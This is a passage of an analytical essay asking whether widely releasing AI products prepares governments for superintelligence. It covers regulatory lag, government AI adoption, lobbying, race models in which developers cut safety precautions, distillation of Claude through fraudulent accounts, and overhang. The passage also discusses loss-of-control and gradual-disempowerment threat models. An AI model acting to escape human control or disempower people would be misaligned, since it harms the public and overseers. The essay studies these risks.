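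US officials also acted before one model reached the public. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) mentions that the government halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable model in June over cybersecurity concerns. Officials evidently don't need to wait for public use if they know enough about an unreleased model.

Congress has been much slower. Eleven AI bills passed committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By December, four years after ChatGPT's release, there were three serious proposals for a federal regulator that could block dangerous models, but none had been adopted (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). One of them would require approval before each release of an advanced model.

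### How the delays compare with the pace of new models

OpenAI released GPT-4, GPT-4o and its first reasoning models in the 32 months between ChatGPT's launch and the day the European rules began to apply. GPT-5 came out five days later. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every six months, it grows about 40-fold in 32 months.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the legislators. A good law doesn't need rewriting for every model, and the EU AI Act's definition of general-purpose AI covers GPT-5 as well as the first ChatGPT. Gstrein and colleagues see the Act as a shift from reacting to technology to governing it in advance. Once a regulator exists, it can respond to the next model far sooner than a parliament could. So the long delay may occur only once, while the regulator is being set up, if the law gives it enough power and it can understand what it inspects.

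Whether a delay of three or four years is acceptable depends on when superintelligence arrives. Governments have time to make several mistakes and correct them if it is 30 years away, but if it is three years away, a country that starts now may finish just in time or not at all. Nobody knows when it will arrive, so the dates can't confirm the fourth premise, though they make it hard to assume that ordinary legislation will keep up.

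### The government adoption gap

Officials may also need to use AI to govern it. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, published by the research organisation Forethought, Vaintrob (2025) argues that the US government is falling behind private companies in adopting AI, and that this could leave it unable to respond to dangers from AI. Without good AI tools, a regulator might not be able to check whether companies comply, especially if AI systems take many more actions than people can review.

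Vaintrob cites evidence that government lags behind the private sector in using AI. Private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI, and the Department of Defense accounted for 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts, so the civilian agencies that would regulate AI had very little AI themselves. She attributes the lag to a shortage of technical staff, slow purchasing, old computer systems, legal requirements and poor incentives. The incentives are poor because an official who tries something new risks blame and gains little if it works.

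A constant lag in adopting AI can become more serious as AI improves. Suppose an agency always uses AI that is one year old, and the length of tasks AI can do doubles every six months. When companies have AI that can do four-hour tasks, the agency's AI can do one-hour tasks. Two years later, the companies' AI can do 64-hour tasks and the agency's can do 16-hour tasks. The agency is still a year behind, but it can't use its AI to check work that the AI couldn't do itself.

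Agencies that delay adopting AI could also end up rushing to adopt it during a crisis, when they might skip the staff training and safeguard testing that gradual adoption allows. Vaintrob recommends simpler purchasing, better pay for technical staff, and teams of outside experts ready to join the government in an emergency.

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that AI adoption had accelerated but remained concentrated in a handful of large agencies.

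This case for government use gives only limited support for wide release. Commercial products are useful to officials, and OpenAI made a version of ChatGPT for US agencies in January 2025. But an agency that hasn't been able to buy last year's model won't benefit from another launch. A developer could also give regulators a model without releasing it to the public.

Government adoption of AI also has dangers. Vaintrob warns that agencies could come to depend on the companies they are supposed to oversee, and that whoever controls a government's AI could use it to subvert democratic decisions. A later Forethought article, *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, places particular emphasis on the dangers in the military, intelligence and police. As AI replaces people there, fewer officials will be able to refuse an unlawful order.

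### The case for expecting slow change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think institutions will have much more time than this. In *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish progress in AI methods from the slower work of building applications and the even slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. They expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades, even if the methods improve quickly.

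"AI as Normal Technology" compares AI with electricity. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because owners had to redesign buildings and change how they trained workers and organised production. People can have access to an AI product without relying on it, so AI adoption may look faster than it is. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

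Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because each test on real roads could hurt someone. A tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors would do only after suspecting an infection. Organisations learn from such failures and become cautious, and regulators can add requirements while adoption is still low.

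Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the usual idea of superintelligence, because they don't think intelligence is a single quantity on which AI could rise far above humans. They care more about power to change the world, which they think people gain by using AI. They therefore want society to limit how much power AI systems get, and regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative. They prefer a policy of resilience, which includes technical expertise in government, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and defences against known risks. Most of these measures would be useful whatever AI turns out to be. They also favour competition and open models, but accept that these could make a superintelligence harder to control.

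The essay supports wide availability of AI, but defenders of release can't easily use it to argue that release prepares society for superintelligence. Its claim that institutions have time rests partly on the belief that nothing like superintelligence is coming soon, so people who expect superintelligence within a few years can't rely on it. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that change is slow in safety-critical fields but argues that AI could change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology.

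Adoption is also not equally slow for everyone. Criminals have no procurement rules and can tolerate more failures than hospitals can. A fraudster may find a tool useful even if it works in only one case out of a hundred, whereas a hospital can't use one that fails in one case out of ten. If attackers adopt AI in months and hospitals take years to strengthen their defences, the hospitals' slow adoption adds to the risk.

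The attack on Hugging Face is hard to reconcile with the essay's view that risks come mainly from deployment, since the model hadn't been deployed to the public. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that this was an ordinary security failure, with ordinary remedies such as better isolation and fewer permissions. That may be right for this attack, but the new ability led to harm without a slow process of adoption first.

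Product launches can also mislead people about how much time they have to prepare. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor note that interest in their essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed some users. They found this strange, because one product update is poor evidence about where AI is going. A legislator who concluded from that disappointment in August 2025 that the danger had passed would have been mistaken.

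### OpenAI's view of regulation in 2025

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) describes two possible futures. In one, AI behaves like a normal technology, and conventional policy should work. In the other, superintelligence develops and spreads faster than anything before it. OpenAI said that AI at roughly the level of November 2025 should spread everywhere, and that most developers and almost all uses should face "minimal additional regulatory burdens". It particularly opposed different rules in each of the 50 states. For the second future, OpenAI doubted that typical regulation could do much and expected to work closely with the executive branches of several governments.

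This is in some tension with OpenAI's 2023 case for gradual deployment, which included time to regulate among the benefits. If governments should add little regulation now, and ordinary regulation won't work later, it isn't clear when lessons from release would become law. OpenAI could answer that preparation need not mean restricting today's products. In the same statement it called for shared safety standards, regular measurement of AI's effects and a network of defenders like the one that developed around cybersecurity. Governments could also pass a law now that takes effect only when a model reaches a certain capability. That would fit both arguments, but they would have to write the law and build the agency before such a model exists.

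The company has since moved towards supporting limits on superintelligence. The delay in the earlier cases matters because a government that waited until a dangerous capability was obvious, and then took 32 months to act, would be regulating a technology that had changed several times.

### Control after a technology has spread

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

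Wide release makes the effects of a technology visible sooner, but it can also make the technology harder to control sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman's example of schools that can't give up language models illustrates this Collingridge dilemma. By the time the harm is clear, the schools may have dropped some courses and hired teachers who have never worked without AI. Collingridge favoured decisions that are easy to correct, which is another reason to prefer small trials.

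A defender of release could say that a company that builds superintelligence in secret may learn little about its social effects and then release something that nobody can control. Early products come out while AI is still weak enough to regulate. Whether they help depends on how quickly regulators act compared with how quickly people become dependent on AI.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, extends the worry about dependence to society as a whole. It argues that people could lose control of their future even if no AI seizes power. Governments and companies currently have to care about people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI does more of this work, governments and companies need people less. For example, a state that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to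 citizens who no longer pay much tax. Those companies can use their wealth to influence the state's laws, which can lead to more automation.

A government could become dependent on AI through a series of steps, none of which looks dangerous. A minister might accept AI advice because it is usually better, then cut the staff who could have checked it. Bernardi and colleagues describe a similar path, in which institutions hand over important decisions because AI seems more efficient, and then need other AI systems to audit the results. Their suggested responses include limiting automation in high-stakes roles and requiring people to take part in certain decisions.

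Narayanan and Kapoor expect more jobs to consist of supervising AI, partly because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to make business sense. This argument is reasonable while AI makes mistakes that people can catch. It is weaker for AI that is usually right, because a company that keeps its human supervisors is then paying for staff its competitors have dropped.

The argument about disempowerment applies to AI adoption in general, so it isn't decisive against releasing products. A government can become dependent even on a model that only it can use. But release spreads dependence quickly across many institutions at once, including those that would later have to impose limits. The risk of dependence also complicates Vaintrob's proposal, because governments need enough AI to oversee companies while keeping enough people who can do the work without it.

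### Lobbying and elections

Companies can spend the money they earn from AI products on influencing the rules. OpenAI spent $380,000 on federal lobbying in 2023, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025). It spent $2.22 million in the first half of 2026, and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) gives $1.53 million for the third quarter. That makes $3.75 million in nine months, about ten times its total for 2023. Anthropic spent $5.64 million over the same nine months.

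These sums are small for companies of this size, and not all of the money is spent on preventing regulation. In the third quarter, OpenAI lobbied on subjects including cybersecurity evaluations, safety oversight and legal protection for developers who share information with competitors. Some of that lobbying could help society prepare. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said the lobbying was as much about deterring regulation as about winning government support for the industry.

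Older products also pay for much of the lobbying. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, and Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). These three companies were rich long before ChatGPT and could have afforded this even if nobody had released a chatbot.

Election spending was larger. Leading the Future, a political group that wants light regulation, had raised more than $100 million by late 2025 from donors including OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Its first target was Alex Bores, the main sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that he lost a congressional primary in June 2026 after the group spent $8 million against him. Public First,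 a rival group that wants stricter regulation, spent $15 million supporting him. Its funders include Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

Industry money went to both sides, and the side with more of it lost this race. Over the whole election, Public First spent more than $63 million and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won, as did 41 of Leading the Future's 48, though many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats. Neither record is strong evidence of what the money achieved.

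Public concern can also counter the AI industry's political influence. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes AI groups changing tactics because of a backlash from both parties. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and many have promised investigations of AI companies, but they haven't agreed on how to organise them. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special panel on AI because it would take subjects away from their own committees.

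## Whether release speeds up the race between developers

Releasing AI products widely may leave governments less time to prepare for superintelligence. The fifth premise of the argument for release is that any harm from faster AI development or weaker safety work does not outweigh the gains in preparation. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that deployment might accelerate an unsafe race, so it disagrees with its critics mainly about how large the effect is.

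A release can affect the race in four ways. It shows rivals what is possible, and it gives them answers they can use to train their own models. It also brings in revenue and investment, which the developer can spend on computing power, and it creates a deadline, which can cut safety testing short. A developer can avoid some of these effects but still cause others. For example, it could delay a launch until it has finished its tests, but the launch would still show rivals what is possible.

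### What ChatGPT showed Google

Google had a conversational model, LaMDA, before ChatGPT came out, but had not turned it into a general product. The New York Times's *A New Chat Bot Is a 'Code Red' for Google's Search Business* (2022) reported that Google's management declared a "code red" in response to ChatGPT. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT's launch. Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, added a chatbot to its Bing search engine the next day, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge he wanted people to know that "we made them dance", referring to Google.

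Google learned from ChatGPT's release how many people wanted a chatbot and that a competitor was willing to give them one. It already knew the technique, because its own researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, in 2017.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes something similar in the space race. The United States and the Soviet Union knew about each other's satellite programmes, but the Americans underestimated Soviet progress and President Eisenhower gave speed a low priority. He changed his mind after the Soviets launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the first American satellite was in orbit within four months.

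### Revenue and computing power

OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News's *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) put it at nearly $70 billion in September 2026, but relied on unnamed sources. OpenAI earns this money by selling access to its models, and can spend it on training the next ones.

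Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% from 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). These companies had large profits from advertising, shopping and cloud computing before ChatGPT, so they could have paid for much of this anyway. But they would have had less reason to spend so much if they had not seen customers pay for AI products.

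AI developers would have raised some of their money without releasing anything. By 2025 investors had put billions of dollars into Safe Superintelligence, which had no product. A popular chatbot also uses some of the computing power that its revenue buys, because chips that are answering users can't train a new model at the same time. Revenue therefore probably speeds up development, but by less than one would expect from the totals.

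### Launch dates and safety testing

The Financial Times's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside testers just days to evaluate new models, down from several months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said testers discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

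Faster testing can be just as thorough if a computer does in an hour what used to take a person a week. Automation helps less with dangers that nobody thought to test for, and a tester who needs two months to find such a danger will miss it if given only a week. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI compressed the safety tests of GPT-4o into a single week to meet a launch date. The company denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams.

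Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, resigned in May 2024. He wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research. His statement is good evidence that product work competed with safety work inside OpenAI, since he had to ask for the computing power himself. But it is one side of a dispute, and it doesn't show how much safer OpenAI's models would have been without the products. Leike then joined Anthropic, which also sells a chatbot, so he evidently didn't think selling products always ruins safety research.

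Google seems to have been under similar pressure. Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) reported that an employee who tried Bard before its launch called it "a pathological liar", and that Google launched it anyway. Companies don't always give in, though. OpenAI shelved a model in September 2026 because of its own test results, even though competitors were close behind.

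### Copying a released model

A rival can send a released model millions of questions, collect the answers and train its own model to imitate them. This technique, called distillation, is much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude on a large scale. It said they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with the model, with MiniMax responsible for over 13 million. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

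Anthropic competes with these companies and wants stricter controls on chip exports to China, so its account is not neutral. It also doesn't show how much the copying improved their models. But the figures suggest why wide release makes copying hard to stop. The accounts averaged roughly 700 exchanges each, which is easy to hide among millions of customers. The copying happened even though Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. Creating 24,000 fake accounts would not have been possible if Anthropic had given the model only to a hundred selected firms.

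### A model of the race

Copying narrows the gap between the leading developer and the next one. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple mathematical model of why a narrow gap is dangerous.

In one model of the race, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works safely.

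A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone else's capability and that the leader is ahead of the second team by *d*. The leader then settles on

**safety level = *d* / *e*, or 1 if *d* / *e* is greater than 1.**

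To see why, suppose the enmity is 0.5, the lead is 0.2, and the leader starts with a safety level of 0.6. If the second team accepts defeat, its expected payoff is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. To win, it has to make up the lead by reducing its safety level to just under 0.4. That gives it an expected payoff of almost 0.4, so it prefers to take the risk.

To stay ahead, the leader has to reduce its own precautions until the second team no longer gains by overtaking it, which happens at a safety level of 0.4. Losing is then worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the second team, while winning would require a safety level below 0.2 and so be worth slightly less than 0.2. The leader wins, with a 60% chance of disaster.

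In general, the second team overtakes if *s* − *d* > *s* × (1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d* / *e*. The table gives the results for an enmity of 0.5.

| Leader's advantage (*d*) | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 100% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.05 | 10% | 90% |

Precautions use up some of the leading developer's advantage, so it can take fewer of them as rivals catch up. If copying reduced its lead from 0.2 to 0.05, the chance of disaster would rise from 60% to 90%. Nobody can measure a real company's lead in these units, so these percentages aren't forecasts.

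New competitors also make the race more dangerous in this model. Suppose each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and enmity is still 0.5. The paper's formula gives an average chance of disaster of 42% with two teams and 67% with five, because the top two teams tend to be closer in capability when there are more teams. ChatGPT's success probably encouraged companies to enter the race, so its release may have done more harm by attracting new competitors than by helping existing rivals.

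### How much rivals should know about each other

Rivals can learn from a release how capable its developer is. *Racing to the Precipice* says in its summary that such information increases the danger, but its formulas give more mixed results. The table below applies them to two teams. The wider the range of capabilities, the more winning depends on skill rather than on skipping precautions.

| Enmity | Range of capabilities | Disaster if teams know no capabilities, even their own | Disaster if each team knows only its own | Disaster if each team knows both |
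|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0 to 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

It is always safest for teams to know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities, but companies that test their own models can't realistically stay that ignorant. They may know only their own capabilities or also know the other team's, and either situation can be safer. Teams that know only their own capabilities take risks when they are weak, because they fear that the other team is stronger, while teams that know both take risks when their capabilities are close.

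Emery-Xu and colleagues extended the model to races in which the team with the higher score doesn't always win. They call a race decisive if a small lead makes victory very likely. In most of their cases, the race is safer when rivals know each other's capabilities than when they keep them private. Knowing a rival's capabilities is more dangerous only when the race is highly decisive.

In their main example, the switch happens at a decisiveness of 6. At that value, a team whose score is 0.1 higher wins about 65% of the time, and a team 0.5 higher wins about 95% of the time. The original model is the extreme case in which any lead guarantees victory.

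The Cold War offers a historical example of secrecy making a race worse. In the 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of intercontinental missiles without revealing how many it had. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States built up its own missiles quickly. In 1961 the Americans, who had 40 missiles, learned that the Soviets had four.

The AI race hasn't looked highly decisive so far. OpenAI was well ahead in public products at the end of 2022, but Google and Anthropic both caught up. On this evidence, revealing capabilities probably does less harm than the original model suggests. That could change if AI becomes able to do most AI research, because a developer with a small lead might then extend it very quickly.

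*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives another reason for openness. It models two companies that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. In the model, safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed. If the more capable company gets ahead of that knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits.

Slowing down can then be in the companies' own interest. Suppose that profits grow by 10% a year if both companies develop AI at full speed and by 5% if both keep to the pace of safety knowledge, and that racing carries a constant yearly risk of disaster. By the model's formulas, both do better by slowing down together if that risk is more than 5% a year. When the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome of the kind studied, and it stops being stable only when the risk is high. In between, racing and restraint are both stable, so the companies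 could get stuck in a race that neither wants.

Restraint is also harder to sustain if a company can hide new capabilities until it deploys them. The company can build a lead before its rival notices and responds, and the longer that takes, the more attractive cheating becomes. Frequent releases would shorten the delay, but an outside evaluator could also do so by telling each company about the other's progress, including unreleased models.

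### What the models leave out

*Racing to the Precipice* doesn't model product releases, so it can't show whether a developer should release anything. It treats the race as a single contest with one winner, and it leaves out laws, agreements between teams and anything a team might learn along the way. The paper acknowledges that teams might have only vague information about each other or feel more enmity toward some rivals than others.

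Of the things the model leaves out, learning matters most to the argument about release. Suppose that a developer learns from its users how to take the same precautions with half the slowdown, and that its rivals adopt the method too. The calculation above then gives a safety level of 2 × *d* / *e*, twice as high as before. If the same release halved the developer's lead, the two effects would cancel out. In this version of the model, release makes the race safer only if it reduces the slowdown from precautions by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead.

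The original model also assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. In reality, a careless company in third place might cause one too. Emery-Xu and colleagues changed the model so that the losing team's precautions also affect everyone's safety. They found that both teams then take fewer precautions, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. In the version where teams don't know their capabilities, the safety level falls by up to 45% if both teams' precautions count equally and enmity is 0.9.

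A larger lead may not always make a race safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which analyzes international competition, finds that a team far behind usually avoids a risky technology if enmity is moderate. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in the same model, a larger gap increases the danger when enmity is high. A government that sees no other way to catch up might use an unsafe system.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises a similar worry about officials, who might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind a rival. It also predicts that a race would encourage secrecy, making public debate about the risks harder. Releasing a product to inform the public could therefore undermine that aim if it starts a race that leads companies and governments to reveal less in later years.

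Still, a government might decide that racing isn't worth it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a choice between a race and a moratorium, in which a country that loses the race still keeps part of the benefit if the race ends safely. The size of the winner's advantage has much the same effect as enmity in the older model. Countries that expect to share in the benefits whoever wins have less reason to take risks.

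### How much time ChatGPT may have cost

Defenders of release often reply that rivals would have released similar products anyway. If so, releasing a product changes the date of superintelligence very little. Soon after ChatGPT's launch, two people tried to estimate the size of this effect in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, wrote the post. He had helped develop RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which trains models on people's judgements of their answers and which OpenAI used for ChatGPT. A critic argued that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and was equivalent to about $10 billion of additional investment in AI capabilities.

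They eventually agreed that a $10 billion increase was plausible, because the critic estimated total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, which made the increase only 2% to 5%. Another participant thought those totals were much too high and suggested $50 billion for the major companies, which would make $10 billion a very large increase.

Christiano estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. He thought ChatGPT had such an impact because people had underestimated language models, and that they would have realized this eventually anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. A critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected the investment ChatGPT attracted to go more directly to building AGI than most AI investment did. He also worried that more companies would join the race and that Google and Microsoft would be less careful than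 the specialist AI companies.

These estimates allow a rough test of the fifth premise. GPT-4 came out 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If the public would otherwise have realised what AI could do only when GPT-4 came out, ChatGPT let people start preparing 15 weeks earlier, but it also brought superintelligence some weeks closer by speeding up the race.

| Whose estimate | Weeks gained at the start | Weeks lost at the end | Change in time to prepare |
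|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 15 | 1 to 4 | 11 to 14 weeks more |
| His critic | 15 | 8 to 16 | Between 7 weeks more and 1 week less |

ChatGPT probably passes the test on these figures, though only narrowly on the critic's. The result is no more reliable than the estimates, which were informal guesses from early 2023, before companies planned to spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The comparison is also between an earlier release and a later one, since GPT-4 was released too. An extra week to prepare does little good if nobody uses it.

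If another company would have launched a similar chatbot within months, OpenAI's launch did little to speed up the race or to prepare society. Defenders of release who argue that rivals would have launched anyway therefore have to discount its benefits as well as its harms.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) says that forecasters consulted by the company predicted that either delaying the release by a further six months or launching more quietly would reduce how much GPT-4 sped up the race between developers. OpenAI released the model in March 2023, about seven months after it finished training it.

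### Anthropic's decision not to release Claude in 2022

Anthropic held back the first version of Claude, which it trained in the spring of 2022. It said in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it chose to use the model for safety research rather than release it because it wanted to be careful about demonstrating frontier capabilities. It began offering Claude to customers in March 2023, once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

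Anthropic had trained Claude by the spring of 2022, but holding it back didn't prevent the race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Google and Microsoft responded to it. At most, Anthropic delayed the surge of competition by about half a year.

Those months may still have been useful. If Claude had been the first popular chatbot, Google might have declared its code red in the summer. Nobody can be sure, because a chatbot from an unknown company might have attracted much less attention, and even OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to become so popular.

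The case does show how little one company can do alone to delay public access. Google was also holding back its chatbot in 2022, so at least two of the three developers were cautious, and the least cautious one decided when the public would get access. Suppose three developers each have an independent 30% chance of releasing a chatbot in a given year. The chance that at least one releases is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. With ten developers, it is about 97%. Restraint therefore has a much larger effect if developers agree on it, or if a government requires it, than if each decides separately.

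Rivals' behaviour can also change what a cautious company is willing to do later, and some developers have written this into their safety rules. Anthropic released Claude in 2023 partly because others had already released similar models.

### Overhang

Another reply is that holding back makes later progress more sudden because it creates an overhang, which is unused potential such as spare computing power or an untapped ability in a model. Suppose the computing power available for training doubles every year. Developers who use all of it train each year's models with twice as much as the year before. If they stop for three years, their next models can use eight times as much as their last.

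*Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond* reproduces a passage from OpenAI's 2023 essay on AGI in which Altman distinguished the time until AGI arrives from the speed of "takeoff", the progress from the first AGI to much stronger systems. He said many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was for AGI to arrive soon and for takeoff to be slow. He thought an early arrival would leave less spare computing power for a sudden takeoff and make coordination easier.

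One reader was puzzled by this, because companies in 2023 could still have spent far more than they did, so if AGI had arrived then, they could have increased its computing power enormously. Another reader answered that Altman was comparing an early arrival with a later one. After ten more years of progress in chips, AGI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop, and it would be much harder to control who built it. Both points are reasonable. An early arrival reduces the overhang from better chips but leaves the overhang from unspent money.

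A third reader accepted that short timelines might help coordination, but only if companies tried to coordinate. He thought ChatGPT had shortened timelines and made coordination worse.

Christiano made the argument more carefully in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He was discussing language-model agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task in several steps. Companies were investing little in these agents at the time, so he expected early improvements to use up easy discoveries that somebody would otherwise make later. He guessed that speeding up progress by one day then would slow it by half a day later.

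Christiano also thought that a day later was worth about twice as much as a day now, since researchers would be able to study more dangerous systems and governments would take them more seriously. The half day gained later would then be worth as much as the whole day lost now, so he was ambivalent about speeding up agents. He was much more confident about publishing information on what models can do, and guessed that its benefits were five to ten times as large as its downsides.

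*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, from the AI safety company Conjecture, objected that progress grows exponentially, so a small increase now has large effects later. The gain in capability does grow over time, but the amount of time lost may not. If AI capability doubles every six months and a release raises it by 2%, AI reaches every later level about five days sooner, whether that level is one year away or ten. More time is lost if the release also raises the growth rate, for example by attracting more investment every year, and less is lost if growth runs into limits, as Christiano expects.

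### Whether developers' spending fits the overhang argument

After Sam Altman sought funding to expand chip production, Obsolete's *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* objected that someone who worries about spare computing power has little reason to want more chips. The more chips the world builds, the more a later takeoff can use.

Christiano's argument supports the objection. He distinguished between buying existing chips and increasing the supply. A company that buys every available chip uses up an overhang. It gets an immediate boost, but has to wait for manufacturers to build more chips before it gets another. He put improvements in the quality and quantity of computing power "well below 0" on the scale where agents scored 0.5, which means that speeding them up today also means losing time later. If the value were −0.5, losing a day now would mean losing another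 half day later.

By this measure, the $725 billion that four companies planned to spend in 2026 is hard to defend as a way to avoid a sudden jump, because much of it pays for new data centres and encourages manufacturers to produce more chips.

One possible defence is that chips already running at full capacity aren't spare, so development can be fast without creating an overhang. Another is that spending can't grow by 77% a year for long, because it would reach about $4 trillion in 2029, more than the annual output of all but a few countries. Once companies approach the limit of what they can afford, they can no longer cause a sudden jump just by spending more. But a developer that argues this way is accepting less time to prepare in exchange for smoother progress, and must show that this is worthwhile.

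The overhang argument also bears more on training than on release. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* points out that a moratorium on large training runs would increase the overhang. A company that keeps training models but doesn't release them creates no spare computing power, though the public goes on underestimating AI until somebody reveals what it can do. Wide release prevents that, but publishing test results or demonstrations could prevent much of it too, while bringing in less revenue to fund the race and giving rivals no model to copy.

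### Competition and the power of one company

Competition can help keep any one company from gaining too much power, a benefit that the race models mostly ignore. A company that builds superintelligence far ahead of everyone else may be very careful and still end up with more power than anyone should have. Altman's argument for keeping power out of a few hands is partly about this danger. *Racing to the Precipice* recommends that teams merge to reduce the risk of disaster, but its formulas count the winner's success as good for the winner however it uses its power, and they leave out the harm to everyone outside the race.

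Fudenberg and Koh mention that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter in 2026 urging the US government to support international work on the tools needed to control the pace of frontier AI development. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies and their profits.

Releasing products doesn't guarantee competition. A company with the best model may attract most of the customers and use their money to extend its lead. Weaker companies can catch up by copying the leader, but this also shortens the lead that might have given it time for precautions. The danger of a race depends on how hostile the competitors are as well as how many there are. Several companies that share safety research and expect to survive a rival's success can compete more safely than two that regard defeat as a catastrophe.

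## Keeping the strongest models inside the company

The simplest alternative to wide release is to keep the strongest models inside the company. A developer could sell nothing until it has built superintelligence, or it could sell weaker models while using the stronger ones itself. A developer that sells nothing gives its rivals no product to copy and has no launch date to meet.

### The straight shot

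Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) planned to sell nothing until it had built superintelligence, an approach known as the "straight shot". Ilya Sutskever announced the company in 2024, soon after leaving OpenAI. GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?* quotes him telling Bloomberg that SSI's first product would be safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until then. He wanted to insulate the company from the demands of a complicated product and from a "competitive rat race".

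This plan largely avoids the ways releases speed up the race, but a company can race without customers. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* sell nothing but still reduce their precautions when a rival gets close. If SSI learned that OpenAI was a few months away from superintelligence, it would face the same choice between speed and safety.

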